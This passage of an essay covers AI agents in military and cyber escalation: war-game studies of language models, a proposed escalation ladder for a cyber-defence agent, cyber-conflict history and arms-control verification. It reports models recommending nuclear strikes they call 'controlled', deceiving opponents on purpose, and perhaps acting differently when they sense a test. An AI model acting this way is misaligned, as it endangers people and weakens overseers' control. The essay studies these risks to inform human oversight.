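The gap between 95% and 2% is also smaller than it looks, because Payne's 95% is a share of games and the 2% is a share of answers. On Payne's figures, models chose a limited nuclear strike or something higher 28 times with at least one turn left. If both sides had also done so on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, so the share of choices was between about 4% and 11%. The Axios headline *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) suggests a stronger preference than this, and a commentary in War on the Rocks describes the study as more carefully caveated than most of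 the headlines about it.

A low rate per answer is not very reassuring if an agent makes many decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of answers, the highest rate among the eight models. At that rate, a run of 40 independent decisions would have a 54% chance of including at least one such recommendation.

The answers were also unstable. All five attempts at a question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by up to 8.3 percentage points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't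 call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate. But war games between invented countries can miss this effect.

Multiple-choice questions leave out options that a real adviser might offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the topics, most of the alternatives the models suggested combined the listed options or added conditions to them. The researchers point out that military planners usually give leaders a short list of options to compare.

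### From a game to a real crisis

Neither of the 2026 studies included human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says it found that the models were significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses could be more aggressive and shifted when the scenario changed.

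Human players in a war game don't face real consequences either, but they can imagine dying in a nuclear war. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers a less comforting explanation, that human restraint may be weaker than it seems because it has never faced enough pressure. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and no great-power crisis in that time has ended in their use.

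A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but nation names like Red and Purple strongly suggest one. A model that suspects it is in a game might attack freely because nobody will die, or behave well because it expects someone to grade it. These reactions would bias the results in opposite directions, so researchers can't simply adjust for them.

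Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and argue that a military would also give a real system goals and historical background. Payne stresses that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He wants to learn where the models reason like people, so that researchers can use them to study crises.

The experiments give good reason to think that a model's restraint can depend on the wording of a briefing, the reward, the country it advises and chance. The operator of an automated defence should therefore set limits that the model can't reinterpret. We can't estimate from these experiments how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

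### Four rungs for a cyber-defence agent

Suppose a government agency uses an AI agent to protect an electricity network. The agency could give the agent the following ladder, with invented times and approvals.

| Rung | Permitted speed | Human approval | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block a suspicious address | Immediately | None, but the agent records it | The block ends after 15 minutes unless there is new evidence |
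| 2. Isolate one of the agency's own machines | Within seconds | An operator reviews it within 10 minutes | Staff check or rebuild the machine and reconnect it |
| 3. Disrupt the attacker's server | At least an hour after a request | Two senior officials, after trying to contact the server's owner | The operation stops after 30 minutes, and continuing needs new approval |
| 4. Strike other systems belonging to whoever owns the server | Days, and never by the agent | The head of government | The government states what would end the strikes and keeps a line open to the other side |

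The agent detects an intruder and blocks its address. The intruder switches to new addresses and reaches a machine that controls a substation, so the agent isolates the machine and alerts an operator. This cuts off the intruder's access without affecting anything outside the agency's network. If the agent had been allowed to disrupt the server the intruder was using, it might have shut down a hospital computer that the intruder had taken over.

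The most important threshold is between the second and third rungs, where the response leaves the agency's own network. The agency should enforce it by keeping the tools and passwords for the higher rungs away from the agent. Instructing the agent to respond in a controlled way would be much weaker, since GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes in Payne's experiment as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

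De-escalation should not depend on the agent either. Payne's models sometimes reduced their level of violence but never offered a concession, and an agent with the same tendency might keep renewing its own attack. If each response expires unless someone other than the agent renews it, the conflict de-escalates by default.

The drawback of this ladder is that the attacker's server can keep running for at least an hour. If an attack could black out a city in ten minutes, only the first two rungs would be quick enough to help, and the agency would need backup equipment in case both failed.

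### How a rival could use the ladder

A rival that knows the rungs of an escalation ladder can stay just below the next one. If the defending agent isolates a machine after someone copies 1,000 files in an hour, the rival can copy 999 an hour and take almost 24,000 a day. A daily limit would stop this, but the rival could then spread the theft over a month. The agent has to consider small steps together, as a bank does when it links suspicious payments.

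The agency could also keep secret its trigger, the intensity at which it responds to an attack. Suppose a rival gains 1 point for each unit of intensity in its attack, up to 10, but loses *c* points if the agency responds. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10, an attack of intensity *x* in that range has a (*x* − 2)/8 chance of drawing a response, so the rival gains *x* − *c*(*x* − 2)/8 points on average.

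| Cost of the response to the rival | Known trigger at 6 | Secret trigger between 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Attacks just below 6 and gains almost 6 | Attacks at 2 and gains 2 |
| 5 points | Attacks just below 6 and gains almost 6 | Attacks at 10 and gains 5 after the response |

Secrecy makes the rival more careful only if it loses more than 8 points from the response. If the response is milder, the rival stops trying to avoid it and attacks as hard as it can. A severe response deters the rival in this example, but a real rival that misjudged a secret trigger could start a serious conflict by mistake. The agency could therefore hide the exact triggers for blocking and isolating, since those responses harm nobody outside its network, and publicise what would lead it to act beyond that network.

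A rival may also want the agent to escalate. It could set off false alarms on 50 machines so that the agent itself cuts off the electricity by isolating them all. A cap on how many machines the agent may isolate without approval helps to prevent this. The rival could also attack through a third country's server and hope that the agency strikes back at the wrong target. The hour's delay before the third rung leaves time to discover the deception.

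### When the two sides see different rungs

An escalation ladder restrains both sides only if they agree on which step one of them has just taken. If the agency isolates 30 machines to contain an intruder, its rival may think the agency is protecting those machines before launching an attack. Intruders who are only spying can look the same as intruders preparing sabotage.

Models in Payne's games misread one another several times. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation but often went further than it had announced at high ones. GPT-5.2 took this as a sign that Claude couldn't judge its own actions, but Claude's private reasoning described a deliberate strategy. Models could have told their opponents that an escalation was an accident, but some planned to benefit from seeming reckless instead.

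Two sides using the same model could still disagree. In Jensen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question 42% of the time. A model that changes its recommendation this often may also judge a rival's move inconsistently.

The two sides could define rungs by effects that both can observe, such as "any change to a computer outside your own network", which is easier to check than "an aggressive act". They would also need a way to report accidents quickly, with evidence the other side could believe. States have so far mostly kept their cyber operations below the level of armed force, but people have usually had time to interpret what happened.

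### Flash war

Automated agents could remove that time and start the kind of "flash war" that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn of.

Suppose two agencies each run an AI agent that answers the other agent's latest step by going one rung higher on the escalation ladder, and each response takes a fifth of a second. A false alarm leads the first agent to block an address. The second isolates its machines, the first disrupts a server, and the second strikes the server's owner. The exchange goes from the lowest rung to the highest in 0.6 seconds.

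If both agents follow the four-rung ladder, or only the first agency's agent does, the exchange stops at the second rung because the next step requires human involvement. If only the second agency's agent follows it, the first still disrupts a server, but the second can't answer with a strike. One careful side can therefore stop the escalation, although it may have to absorb an attack without replying in kind. Unlike a defender that pauses its whole program, it can keep blocking intruders.

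Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed make people more likely to start a nuclear war. If a conflict reaches the third rung of the escalation ladder before officials learn of it, they may have little idea who started it.

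The delay before the third rung could add to the pressure. If the agency announces that it will disrupt a server in an hour, its rival may decide to strike before the hour is up. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that an AI agent might react the same way. The agency would do better to use the hour to check the evidence and contact the server's owner, without announcing a countdown.

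## Cyber conflict between states: thresholds that have held and why

States have attacked each other's computers for more than 30 years, but the victims have hardly ever replied with armed force. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) identifies two exceptions: a US drone campaign against the Islamic State group in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas's cyber operatives in 2019. Neither target was a state, and neither response widened the conflict. Replies between states tend to stay small. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of incidents from 2000 to 2014, by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues, in which replies were usually within one step of the original attack in severity.

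No higher authority settles cyber conflicts between states, and no treaty defines which cyberattacks would justify a war. States' restraint may come from the technology, the people in charge or luck, and whether it would survive automation depends on which of these explains it.

### What makes a threshold strong

An escalation threshold can depend on the weapon, as with nuclear weapons, or on the damage, as with attacks on civilians (Schneider, 2020, *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, slides). The strategist Bernard Brodie called the introduction of a new type of weapon a "firebreak".

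According to Schneider, a threshold is stronger when the parties agree on its definition, when it has a long history, and when crossing it is public and does direct damage. Cyberattacks do badly on most of these criteria, because attackers usually hide them and the damage is often indirect. She puts operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom of the escalation ladder, alongside sanctions and spying. It is uncertain where on the ladder a cyberattack that kills people or reaches nuclear command systems belongs.

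The United States also wants two thresholds that are hard to combine. Its military disrupts hackers inside foreign networks, a policy called "defend forward", and wants other states to see this as too minor to answer with violence. But it wants them to expect severe punishment for a major cyberattack on the United States. Schneider calls this a hypocrisy problem and suggests a no-first-use policy as part of the solution.

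### The same damage from different weapons

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, a 2019 journal article by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, argues against the view that only damage matters in how people want to respond to an attack. On that view, people would want the same response to a cyberattack and an airstrike that killed the same number. Kreps and Schneider described a survey experiment on the question in an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site.

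In an experiment by Kreps and Schneider, almost 1,100 US citizens recruited through an online labour market each read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The attacks differed in the weapon used (cyberattack, airstrike or nuclear attack) and in the severity of the consequences. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes was 42% after a cyberattack, 55% after an airstrike and 62% after a nuclear attack.

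The weapon therefore made a difference of 13 to 20 percentage points. The exact size is uncertain because respondents were divided among at least six versions of the story. If they were divided equally, each version had fewer than 200 people, and sampling error alone could move the 13-point gap by about 10 points either way. Support for bombing another country was still high, at 42%.

Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, or found it less frightening than bombs. They also mention that cyberattackers are harder to identify. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) tested this last explanation by varying the weapon, the damage, and when and how certainly the attacker was identified. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and secrecy about the attacker had the largest effect. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*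 (2024), a survey experiment with 2,025 Americans, also found less support for retaliation when the attacker's identity was less certain.

So some of the apparent reluctance to retaliate for a cyberattack may be doubt about whom to punish. If so, the threshold could weaken as attribution improves. These surveys also measure public opinion, not the views of the officials who decide whether to retaliate. Kreps and Schneider report that US decision-makers in crisis war games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

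### Weak weapons, tacit bargaining or luck

Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber weapons are poorly suited to escalation. To answer an attack on its banks by blacking out its rival's capital, a state would need access to the grid's control systems, which can take months to obtain, and malware written for that equipment. Unlike a bomb, which can hit a hangar or a factory, malware that disables one version of a program may do nothing to the next. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.

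A blackout caused by a cyberattack may not do much damage. Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than 8.5 million people in 2012, some of them for weeks, and the outages caused about 50 of the storm's 159 US deaths. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to 225,000 customers for several hours, with no reported deaths. Such an attack also reveals the attacker's tools and may end its access to a network it was using to spy. Each side then has to rebuild its access, which gives leaders time to talk.

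States can prepare cyber attacks by breaking into networks in peacetime, and in 2018 there were reports of Russian malware in US infrastructure. But Borghard and Lonergan argue that defenders may find such malware before a crisis, and that the attacker would struggle to replace it after the first exchange. They also accept that a lack of cyber weapons can be dangerous, because a state with a great deal at stake and no cyber option might use missiles instead.

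Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett attribute the restraint to tacit bargaining. Rivals who are constantly in each other's networks learn what the other side tolerates and settle into what they call "agreed competition". This can explain why replies match the original attack so closely, even when a state has stronger tools. A cyber reply also lets a leader respond without sending troops. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses summarises research suggesting that cyber operations have given great powers a way out of crises.

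This kind of bargaining requires each side to observe the other, so a complete observation firebreak would prevent it. But if states were bargaining through attacks, a reply should change what the rival does next, and Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found little sign of that. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote in a study quoted by The Washington Post.

These thresholds may also have held partly through luck. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) attributes this stability to circumstances and examines how they could change so that cyber capabilities make war more likely. *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (Healey, 2022) repeated the warning two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion.

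Even if no cyberattack has started a war, that record may prove little about the risk of escalation. To use invented figures, suppose states have launched 200 serious cyberattacks, each with an independent 0.3% chance of starting a war. The chance that none did is 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%. After 2,000 such attacks, it would be about 0.2%.

### Stuxnet and the attacks attributed to Iran

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had destroyed about 1,000 of the several thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It also infected computers around the world, but it did physical damage only at Natanz because its designers had tailored it to the plant's Siemens controllers.

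Stuxnet's code and target are well established. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

In 2012, malware erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and floods of traffic disrupted the websites of US banks. US officials blamed Iran for both. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, but the case has not gone to trial. If Iran was responsible, its motive may have been revenge for Stuxnet, or for new sanctions on its oil and banks.

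If Iran's cyberattacks after Stuxnet were revenge, it chose easier targets partly because it had no quick way to destroy comparable American equipment. But Iran also had missiles and allied armed groups, and a shortage of cyber weapons can't explain why it didn't use them. The limited damage from Stuxnet and the fear of a war with the United States are better explanations. It probably also helped that Stuxnet looked like faulty machinery at first and that Iran had no single moment at which it had to respond.

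The exchange also fits tacit bargaining, since both sides stayed in cyberspace. But wiping an oil company's computers is very different from breaking centrifuges, and there is no clear evidence that the two sides saw them as equivalent.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data on the computers it reached. It quickly spread beyond Ukraine to multinational companies. Borghard and Lonergan give losses of $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, and an estimated total of $10 billion. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

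In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies responsibility. The attribution is more convincing because several governments made it and prosecutors later published detailed allegations, but much of the intelligence behind it remains secret.

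NotPetya did $10 billion in damage, yet governments took eight months to name the state responsible and then responded mainly with sanctions and indictments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that cyberattacks do too little damage to cause escalation. The same governments would probably have responded faster and more forcefully to a bombing that did as much damage. The use of malware rather than bombs seems to have mattered, as in Kreps and Schneider's survey, and so does the lack of a clear death toll. Most companies had also restored their systems by the time governments named a culprit.

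Luck is a more plausible explanation here than tacit bargaining. The malware damaged companies in Denmark and the United States that were not part of any exchange between Russia and Ukraine. It also damaged Russian companies, which suggests that the attackers did not fully control where it went. The same malware could have shut down hospitals across a country, or reached a military network during a confrontation between nuclear powers.

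### What AI agents have done so far

States have begun to use AI in cyber operations, but the known cases involve spying more than sabotage. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write commands as it ran, according to Schneier on Security. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it believed was probably the work of the Chinese state. AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

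A campaign against Taiwan's government in July 2026 was even more automated. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel for four days. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one method failed, the system assigned another agent to look for an alternative. The agents then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, although Inc. Russia notes that no published evidence shows they gained access.

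The attackers built the system from two freely available programs and used no previously unknown flaws. Experts quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* doubted that it was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the targets and set the goals. Dream, the Israeli company that found the evidence, thought a link to China was highly probable because the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese. Dream did not attribute the campaign to a state, and Taiwan confirmed the attack without naming a country.

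In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The system, which Google named exploit_agent, compares software before and after a patch to find the flaw the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and uses it on anyone who hasn't yet updated (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge could have studied each other's patches in the same way. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, and nothing published so far ties the attack to a state.

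None of these cases tests the threshold of armed force very hard. States have long tolerated espionage, and stolen personnel records are an ordinary result of it.

### Faster preparation and tools that cost less to lose

Automation most weakens the restraints that come from the amount of work an attack takes. Schneier on Security suggests that attackers could look for flaws during an operation instead of months ahead. The table shows how this could affect a state that starts building a new tool whenever its old one stops working. The times are invented, except for the six-month tool lifespan, which Nakasone mentioned.

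| Time to build a tool | Time before it stops working | Share of the time the state has a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 33% |
| 1 week | 6 months | 96% |
| 1 week | 1 week | 50% |

In the last row, the defender also uses AI and finds and repairs the flaw within a week. The attacker then has no tool half the time, but each gap lasts only a week, so leaders have much less time to calm a crisis. Defenders will also adopt AI unevenly. A large bank may repair a flaw within days while a regional water company takes months, so a state that wants to retaliate may target the water company.

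Losing a tool also matters less if it can be replaced in a week. Intelligence agencies now hesitate to carry out a destructive attack because it may expose years of spying. If AI agents could easily regain access, the agencies would have less reason to hold back.

Some of the work will be hard to automate. Software alone can't open a mechanical relief valve or cross to a network with no outside connection. Stuxnet's designers reportedly tested it on real equipment. Malware called Triton twice shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant by accident, which led to its discovery. An agent that has never handled the machinery could easily make similar mistakes.

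Tools that make cyberattacks easier might even make armed force less likely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that such tools would also make cyberattacks a more attractive way to retaliate, which could keep a conflict in cyberspace. This would remove the danger Borghard and Lonergan describe, that a state uses missiles because it has no cyber option. But cyberattacks would probably become more frequent and more damaging.

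Automation does little to make cyber threats more credible. A state can test a missile to show that it works, but as War on the Rocks points out, revealing a cyber capability prompts the rival to fix the weakness. This is true no matter how quickly an AI agent found the weakness.

### Doubt about who attacked

AI could make attribution harder or easier. An agent could write its comments in another country's language, work that country's office hours and copy the methods of a known group. Investigators also learn less from free tools, such as those used against Taiwan, than they would from a custom-built program. Google's evidence about the operators of exploit_agent includes comments in Russian, which anyone could have an AI model write.

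However, Otto reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Defenders can also use AI to analyse those traces faster, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 after an attack. But it is harder to find out who sent an intruder than what the intruder did, and even OpenAI did not immediately recognise that attack as the work of its own agents.

More doubt would not necessarily lead to more restraint. In the 2024 survey, the effect of doubt depended on which country respondents suspected. A government may give an ally the benefit of the doubt and assume the worst about a rival, and a third party that wants a conflict between them could imitate the rival. Faster attribution is also dangerous because it shortens the delay that helped keep the responses to Stuxnet and NotPetya limited.

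### Human reluctance

The strongest restraint is that leaders don't want a war, and automating cyberattacks doesn't change how much harm a war would do. A government that lost $10 billion to a cyberattack by an AI agent would have much the same reasons to avoid bombing a nuclear power as governments had in 2017. States would therefore probably use autonomous agents to do more damage to each other, but still try to stay below the level that would provoke an armed response.

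This expectation depends on people making the decision and having time to make it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that states may hand decisions to less qualified agents because they are faster or can handle more cases. An AI agent doesn't answer to voters or have family in the target city. In simulated crises, language models have recommended nuclear threats and strikes often enough to make their judgement unreliable for these decisions.

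More attacks also mean more chances for an accident. In the earlier example, going from 200 attacks to 2,000 made a war almost certain, although no single attack had become more dangerous. To keep the overall risk the same, a state would have to cut the risk of each attack to a tenth. That is difficult with agents whose failures are less well understood than those of ordinary malware.

Autonomy might also give states an excuse. Schneider lists the difference between manned and unmanned weapons as one of the thresholds that depend on the weapon. A state whose agent had caused a disaster could say that nobody ordered it, and the victim might welcome a reason not to retaliate. The excuse would become less convincing with repetition, and states that expected it to work would have less reason to control their agents.

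Some rivals already have channels for explaining an accident. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange messages about cyber incidents. Such channels depend on the political relationship, and in November 2024 the Kremlin said the crisis hotline between the two countries was not in use.

### When an agent reaches a nuclear network

Governments usually have days to find out what happened after an attack on a bank or hospital. They may not have that long after an intrusion into military networks, because some satellites and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) warns that a state could mistake spying on such a system for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The state could then use its nuclear weapons first for fear of losing them.

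Suppose two nuclear powers are already fighting a conventional war, and one sends an AI agent to map the other's air-defence network. The agent finds a connection to a satellite ground station and follows it, because it was told to make the map as complete as possible. The station also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The defenders detect an intruder in the station and can't tell whether the agent is about to switch the warnings off. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so officials who fear a launch is under way can't wait days for a forensic report.

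Human hackers could make the same mistake, but they can sometimes recognise what they have found and ask for instructions. An agent that works without contact with its operators is harder to detect, but it can't ask. Its operators could forbid it to enter nuclear systems, but they would need to know which systems those are. The most capable intelligence services may know this about their main rivals, but criminal groups and states with newer cyber programmes probably won't.

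A stricter rule would keep autonomous agents out of an opponent's military networks during a crisis. A state that followed the rule would lose intelligence when it wanted it most, and its rival could not easily check that it was complying.

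## Arms control and mutual sabotage: agreements about who may observe what

A promise to keep AI agents out of a rival's military networks is worth little if the rival can't check it. States had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and their treaties often specified what each side could observe as well as what it could build. An old model of arms races shows why observation can speed up a race or slow it down.

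### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described an arms race between two states with a pair of equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' stocks of arms, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are how fast those stocks grow. The first state's reaction, *k*, is the extra growth that each unit of the rival's arms provokes. Its restraint, *a*, is how much each unit of its own arms slows further growth, mainly because of the cost. The fear term, *g*, is the growth that suspicion or an old grievance would cause even if neither side had any arms. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* mean the same things for the second state.

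If the two states are alike and start with equal stocks, both equations become d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*. Arms then grow without limit if reaction (*k*) is stronger than restraint (*a*), and settle at *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*) if restraint is stronger.

Suppose both states start to hide their arms. Each now has less to react to, so *k* falls, but each may also fear the worst about what it can't see, so *g* may rise. The table uses invented numbers, with a restraint of 0.6 and both states starting from zero.

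| | Reaction | Fear term | Arms after 2 years | Arms after 10 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms in view | 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 63.6 | No limit |
| Arms hidden, fear unchanged | 0.45 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Arms hidden, fear increased | 0.45 | 3 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 20 |

Secrecy stops the runaway race in both lower rows. But if it also triples the fear term, each state ends up with three times as many arms as it would without the extra fear. For more than four years, each also has more arms than it would have had in the open race.

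In a milder race, secrecy can only do harm. With a reaction of 0.3 and a fear term of 1, arms levels settle at about 3.3 when both sides can see each other's arms. If hiding the arms halves the reaction to 0.15 and raises the fear term to 3, the levels settle at 6.7, twice as high.

Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when US officials could see little of the Soviet missile programme and feared that they would soon face hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, US intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. By then the United States was already building far more of its own.

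Richardson found that his equations closely matched the military budgets of the two European alliances before 1914, though he had only a few years of figures. The model also leaves out domestic politics and assumes that states react mechanically, an assumption that may suit AI agents better than governments. A program has no grievances, but an owner who can't see what rivals are building may train it against the worst attack imaginable, which would have the same effect as a larger fear term in Richardson's equations.

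### The fear of surprise attack

Richardson's model describes how arms accumulate, but not why anyone would use them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained how two sides that both want peace could still end up fighting. A man with a gun goes downstairs at night and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

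For illustration, suppose a state loses 10 points in a war if it strikes first, 40 if its rival does, and nothing if there is peace. If it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, it loses 40*p* points on average by waiting and 10 by striking, so it should wait if *p* is below 25% and strike if *p* is higher. The rival is doing the same calculation, so anything that frightens one side gives the other a reason to be frightened too.

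Observation can keep mutual fear from leading to a first strike. A state that believes there is a 30% chance of attack might strike first. If satellite photographs show its rival's bombers parked and missiles unfuelled, its estimate might fall to 5%, and it would wait. If the rival knows that the state has seen these photographs, it also has less reason to fear a panicked first strike.

But the same photographs show where the missiles are. If they make a first strike so effective that the state loses only 1 point by striking first, it should strike whenever *p* is above 2.5%, so an estimate of 5% is now enough to justify an attack. The most reassuring kind of observation reveals what a rival is doing without making its weapons easier to destroy. Nuclear treaties did this for submarines by letting each side count the launch tubes without obliging anyone to reveal where a submarine was on patrol.

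### What treaties let rivals see

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant spy satellites, or to deliberately hide what the other side needed to see to check compliance.

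The promise not to interfere with each other's observation worked because missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build. Later treaties repeated it, most recently New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. But the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026, ending its ban on interference.

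The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country received at least 72 hours' notice of a flight and could inspect the aircraft and put its own staff on board. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to show most technical secrets. Every member could get copies of the pictures, so small countries without satellites could see the same pictures as their larger neighbours. The United States withdrew in November 2020, accusing Russia of obstructing flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The other members kept the treaty, but they can no longer use it to watch the two countries with the most nuclear weapons.

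Warheads are harder to verify than silos, since an inspector who measures a warhead closely could learn how to build it. With an information barrier, a detector records radiation from a closed container, and a computer checks whether the container holds, say, more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light. Specialists from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm warheads.

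Both sides have to trust the computer, but the owner of the warhead worries that it keeps the secret measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 400 neutrons through to a particular detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with a count of 600, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000. The owner preloads every other detector in the same way, so they all end at 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through would bring the same detector to 1,050.

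The owner could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake, so the owner must prepare two sets. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the warhead under test and which to use on one that both sides accept as genuine. A set that suits the fake has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, which would expose the cheating. Repeated tests make it very likely that the inspector will catch a cheat.

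### Rules for encounters

Other agreements covered only how the two sides dealt with each other, not their weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the original hotline. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, US leaders used it to explain why their warships were moving in the Mediterranean. The two governments have modernised the link several times since, but maintaining the equipment does not ensure that they will be willing to talk. In 2024 the Kremlin said the crisis line was not in use.

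US and Soviet warships also used to shadow each other so closely that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 let them keep watching each other, but at a safe distance. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, requires signals before certain manoeuvres and sets regular meetings to review incidents. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side ends it, and neither has publicly done so.

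A similar agreement for cyber agents might allow them to spy on government networks but forbid them to alter anything in a hospital or a nuclear warning system. A state can check its own networks for changes, so it wouldn't need to inspect its rival's software to notice a violation. However, it might not know whom to blame, because an intruding program, unlike a warship, doesn't display its nationality.

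### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply Cold War thinking to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. At the time, Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. The race they describe is between governments rather than AI systems, but the sabotage they expect would bring AI attackers and AI defenders into conflict inside data centres.

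In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals will therefore prefer to disable the project before it succeeds. A leading AI project is hard to protect because it depends on large data centres, power stations and many employees. States that expect sabotage will not attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

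They set out an example of an escalation ladder, much shorter than Herman Kahn's:

| Step | Examples | Threshold crossed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, spying on their devices and buildings | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly degrading its training, making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code | Overt sabotage |
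| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Use of physical force |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Conflict beyond the AI project |

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which it can detect without spies. A state that relies on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has to act before a rival's project succeeds, so it has to know how far the project has got.

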